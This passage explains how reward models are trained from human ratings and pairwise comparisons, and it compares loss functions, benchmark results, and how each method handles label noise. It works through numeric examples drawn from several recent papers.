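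In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use soft labels, which turn each grade into a probability $p$. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

The ordinal loss comes from Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They assume that an annotator perceives the score gap with logistic noise and picks a grade according to where the perceived gap falls between a series of thresholds $\zeta$. Training estimates the thresholds along with the reward model, so nobody has to decide in advance how much better "much better" is. (The top threshold, $\zeta_4$, is infinite.)

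To see how the objectives differ, suppose the first pair has helpfulness ratings of 3 and 2 and the label "slightly better". The second has ratings of 4 and 1 and the label "much better". The reward model currently gives the answers in each pair scores of 3 and 2, so $\Delta$ is 1 for both. We set the soft labels to 0.75 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second, and the thresholds to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

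| Objective | Loss, "slightly better" | Loss, "much better" | Best gap, "slightly better" | Best gap, "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 3 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 | No limit | No limit |
| With a margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | No limit | No limit |
| With a weight | 0.31 | 0.94 | No limit | No limit |
| Soft label | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.00 | No limit |

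The losses in different rows aren't comparable, but the last two columns show the gap that training moves toward. "No limit" means that a wider gap always lowers the loss. With a margin or a weight, training widens the gap 1.8 or 3 times as fast for the "much better" pair at this point, but it also keeps widening the gap for the "slightly better" pair. Soft labels and the ordinal loss would narrow that gap if it grew to 3.

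The choice of loss can even change which answer wins. Suppose seven people think answer A is slightly better and rate the answers 3 and 2, while three think B is much better and rate them 1 and 4. Minimising each loss over these ten labels gives:

| Objective | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | B ahead by 0.20 |
| Bradley–Terry | A ahead by 0.85 |
| With a margin | A ahead by 1.31 |
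| With a weight | B ahead by 0.25 |
| Soft label | A ahead by 0.16 |
| Ordinal | A ahead by 0.10 |

The plain Bradley–Terry loss gives every preference equal weight, while with regression or the weighted loss, three strong preferences can outweigh seven weak ones. An analyst who sees only the trained models might conclude that ratings and comparisons had revealed different preferences, even though none of the ten people changed their mind or made a mistake.

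Liu and colleagues' soft labels also assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the answer, whichever grades the form offers. This is a form of procedure invariance for the population as a whole. For example, 80% of people might prefer answer A to answer B on a form that counts a tie as half. If 60% pick A and 40% call a tie, the average is still 0.8. But if the tie button draws more people away from A, so that 50% pick A, 40% call a tie and 10% pick B, the average falls to 0.7. "Slightly better" also normally describes the size of a difference, not how many people see it. Everyone might agree that correcting one typo makes an answer slightly better.

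### Benchmark scores

Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. The overall result is the average of four categories. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and some were trained on helpfulness ratings before they were trained on comparisons.

| Objective | One round of training | After a first round on ratings |
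|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry with a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings beat the best one trained only on comparisons by 0.3 points, or about nine tasks if every task counts equally. The sampling error of each score is about half a point, so the difference is negligible. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss makes full use of the labels.

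In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each reward model did better when the judge used the format the model was trained on. RewardBench uses comparisons, yet the model trained on ratings was at no disadvantage, perhaps because the annotators could see both answers when they rated them. Wang and colleagues' early experiments also suggest that a mismatch can hurt performance, since Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences converted from ratings did comparatively badly.

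There is stronger evidence that ratings improve models trained on comparisons than the reverse. Starting from the ratings model improved all three Bradley–Terry models by 1.0 to 1.5 points, while adding comparisons improved the ratings model only with the weighted loss, by 0.7 points. Even the gains from starting with the ratings model may not come from extra information about people's preferences, because a model that already predicts helpfulness is an easier starting point for training than one that has never scored an answer.

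Wang and colleagues raised the combined model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction the second round had moved them. They tried almost thirty sizes for this extra step. If they chose the size by RewardBench score, some of the last 0.4 points is due to luck.

Data quality seems to matter far more than format. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which Llama-3-70B models trained on three other datasets scored at most 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so label noise may explain only part of this gap.

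The gap between the combined model and a competitor, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also depended on who labelled the test questions. On the hard chat questions labelled by humans, the combined model was within 2.2 points of Skywork. On those labelled by GPT-4, it was 11 to 19 points behind. Skywork may have learned GPT-4's particular preferences, because its training data included GPT-4 judgements.

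Training on comparisons also leaves the scores without a fixed meaning. The ratings model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. The combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues advise comparing its scores only between answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed standard therefore needs ratings.

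Training on annotators' written reasons did not help. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two answers and write a justification like the annotators', and it scored 88.1. A version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

### Does an ordinal loss do better?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared four ways of using preference strength on three smaller models, each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging each method's six RewardBench results gives 0.785 for the ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds, 0.768 for the weighted loss, 0.754 for the margin loss and 0.738 for soft labels. The ordinal loss came first in only three of the six cases. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, it scored 0.843 against 0.757 for the weighted loss, but with Zephyr-7B and the same data, it scored 0.768 against 0.781. The weighted loss beat the margin loss in five of the six cases,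 which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results.

Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal model made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. These counts don't depend on the scale of the models' scores. They also claim that the ordinal model's errors are much less severe, because the gap between the scores of two wrongly ranked answers averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83. But the unit of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and they add a penalty that keeps the ordinal thresholds small, which keeps the scores small too. A fair comparison would divide each average by the model's typical score gap.

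The ordinal model can also predict the grade an annotator will give. On test data it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the other models' scores after training, and those models reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. They are a weak comparison, because always predicting "about equal" would be exactly right for 22% of pairs in the whole dataset and within one grade for 55%.

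### Two meanings of 50% noise

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels before training the ordinal model. In one test, they moved labels up or down by one grade at random. In the other, they replaced labels with a random draw from all seven grades, including a tie. The RewardBench averages were:

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
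| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one grade, up or down equally often, did no harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this robustness to systematic errors, but such moves are noise that mostly cancels out. They also never reverse a preference, because "slightly better" can become a tie but not "slightly worse". An annotator who consistently favoured the second answer would be a harder test.

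The scores in the middle column vary by almost 4 points without any clear trend, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance. The differences between training objectives are often no larger than that. Replacing a quarter of the labels lowered the score by 3.9 points but made almost no difference on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654).

The model still scored 0.757 with half the labels replaced. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also tested 50% noise in *PaTaRM*, and their Bradley–Terry model fell to chance. The two results are compatible because Jian and colleagues flipped labels instead of replacing them, so half the labels named the wrong winner.

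Suppose all the original labels correctly favour answer A, and half are then replaced by random grades. The untouched half still favours A, as do three sevenths of the replacements. Another three sevenths favour B, and one seventh are ties. Overall, 71% of labels favour A and 21% favour B, so 77% of the labels that name a winner are right. Flipping half the labels instead would leave 50% favouring A and 50% favouring B, so no amount of data could show which answer is better. The equivalent case for random grades is the last row of Afsharrad and colleagues' test, where they replaced every label and the score fell to 0.532.

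In general, if a share $f$ of labels is flipped at random and people truly prefer A with probability $P$, the observed share for A is

$$f + (1-2f)P$$

With $P$ at 90% and a fifth of the labels flipped, A wins 74% of the time. The inferred utility gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to pick the best answer needs only the right order, so this shrinkage is harmless in principle. However, the developer needs more labels to find the order when there is more noise. When $f$ reaches one half, A's win rate no longer depends on $P$.

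Jian and colleagues' reward model, PaTaRM, learns to rate answers from comparisons. It writes several scored assessments of each answer, and training rewards an assessment of the preferred answer if its score is above the rejected answer's average. PaTaRM partly recovered during training even with half the labels flipped. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which answer is better, so the recovery must have come from what the model had learned earlier. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1 on RewardBench before any of this training, and Jian and colleagues attribute part of the recovery to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Earlier learning isn't always enough, however, because a similar model that compares answers directly did collapse.

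With clean labels and the same base model and training data, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3 to 84.3) but lower on RM-Bench (70.3 to 78.7).

### Noise that varies between answers

These tests spread the noise evenly over all pairs, but real annotators' errors are unlikely to be spread that way. Sun and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, but still choose the better one at least half the time. Under that assumption, the majority doesn't favour the worse answer in any pair.

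Noise in ratings can do more damage if it varies from answer to answer. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers labels such as a thumbs up or down for a single answer. Suppose 90% of people truly like one answer, but 30% of its labels are flipped, so only 66% are positive. Another answer, which 75% of people like, has just 5% of its labels flipped, so 72.5% are positive. The less popular answer now looks better, and collecting more labels won't fix this because the difference in error rates biases the comparison.

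A developer who knows the error rates can easily correct for them. For the first answer, $(0.66 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.60)$ gives back the 90%. But the developer generally can't infer those rates from the labels alone, because an answer that 66% of people like and nobody mislabels would also get 66% positive labels. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates using a small set of clean labels from experts or repeated annotation.

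One of their examples contrasts a reply that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. They treat the first as the true preference and labels for the second as noise, though they also say that both replies are appropriate. Someone who prefers empathy has not made an error, and a model that corrects for their label will learn the preferences of whoever supplied the clean labels.

### Fitting one utility to both formats

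Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings and then on comparisons, which doesn't require the two formats to measure the same thing. The second round uses only comparisons, so the ratings affect the result by setting the starting point. Fageot and colleagues instead fit both kinds of label at once, with a model they call SCoRa.

Each item has a single score $\theta$. A comparison depends on the difference between two items' scores. A rating works like a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, $\theta_0$, marks the boundary between a good and a bad rating. The probabilities of a comparison result $r$ and a rating $t$ are proportional to

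$$f(r)\,e^{r(\theta_b - \theta_c)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_a - \theta_0)}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how answers would be distributed if the two scores were equal. They let each format have its own scale and noise, while $\theta_0$ accounts for a general tendency to rate high or low. The model treats all answers as independent given the scores. Fageot and colleagues prove that the fit has a unique solution and that raising a rating never lowers an item's score relative to the boundary.

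Their simulations used 100 items with known scores, and the model was usually given the correct $f$ and $g$. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and the items were picked at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than both formats combined. The combination did better when comparisons cost several times as much as ratings, accuracy mattered most for the best items, a few items had extreme scores, and the program collected the ratings first and used them to choose which items to compare.

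Under these conditions, ratings give an overview with little labeling effort, but they separate the best items poorly. Suppose two items score 4 and 5 units above the boundary between dislike and like. Under a logistic model, people like them 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and it would take about 760 ratings of each item for that difference to be twice its standard error. In a direct comparison, the better item wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough for its win rate to exceed 50% by twice the standard error.

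The largest gain came in a simulation where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating and the items belonged to five known groups. A correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. How the budget was divided hardly mattered, as long as each format got at least a tenth.

That gain required the equivalent of 100,000 ratings for 100 items. Replacing a tenth of those ratings with comparisons gives 1,250 comparisons and leaves 900 ratings per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one person is unlikely to rate the same item many times independently. Part of the gain also comes from choosing better pairs, since the comparison-only version had no ratings to guide it and picked its pairs at random.

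### When the formats measure different things

Fageot and colleagues' simulations generate ratings and comparisons from the same score, so they can't show what happens if people value different things in each format. A developer with human labels can check this by putting the same utility $v$ into the earlier formulas for ratings and comparisons, with separate bias and noise for each format:

$$\text{rating of A} = a + b v_A + \text{noise}, \qquad P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_A - v_B + c}{s_c}\right)$$

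Here $c$ is a bias towards the first answer, which the developer can estimate by showing each pair in both orders. We can set $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1 so that everything is in rating points.

Suppose that when two answers differ by one point in average rating, the higher-rated one wins 76% of comparisons, once order is balanced. The noise $s_c$ is then 1.4 points, and the model predicts that the higher-rated answer will win 92% of comparisons when the gap is two points. If it actually wins 75%, some assumption in the model is wrong, possibly the shape of the noise rather than the shared utility.

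A more specific test is whether ratings and comparisons weight features of the answers differently. Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is more detailed. Raters care mainly about accuracy and put A one point ahead, but detail counts for more in comparisons, which put B one point ahead. If both formats carry equal weight, a model with a shared utility will estimate a gap near zero and predict an even split. It will treat the conflict as noise, and more labels will reduce the uncertainty of that estimate without making it accurate for either format.

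The developer can detect this by letting the weights on accuracy and detail differ between formats and checking whether that predicts new labels better. Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 suggests that a single utility would fit their data fairly well. Data from people who rate answers one at a time, or who never see the other format, may require a separate utility for each format.
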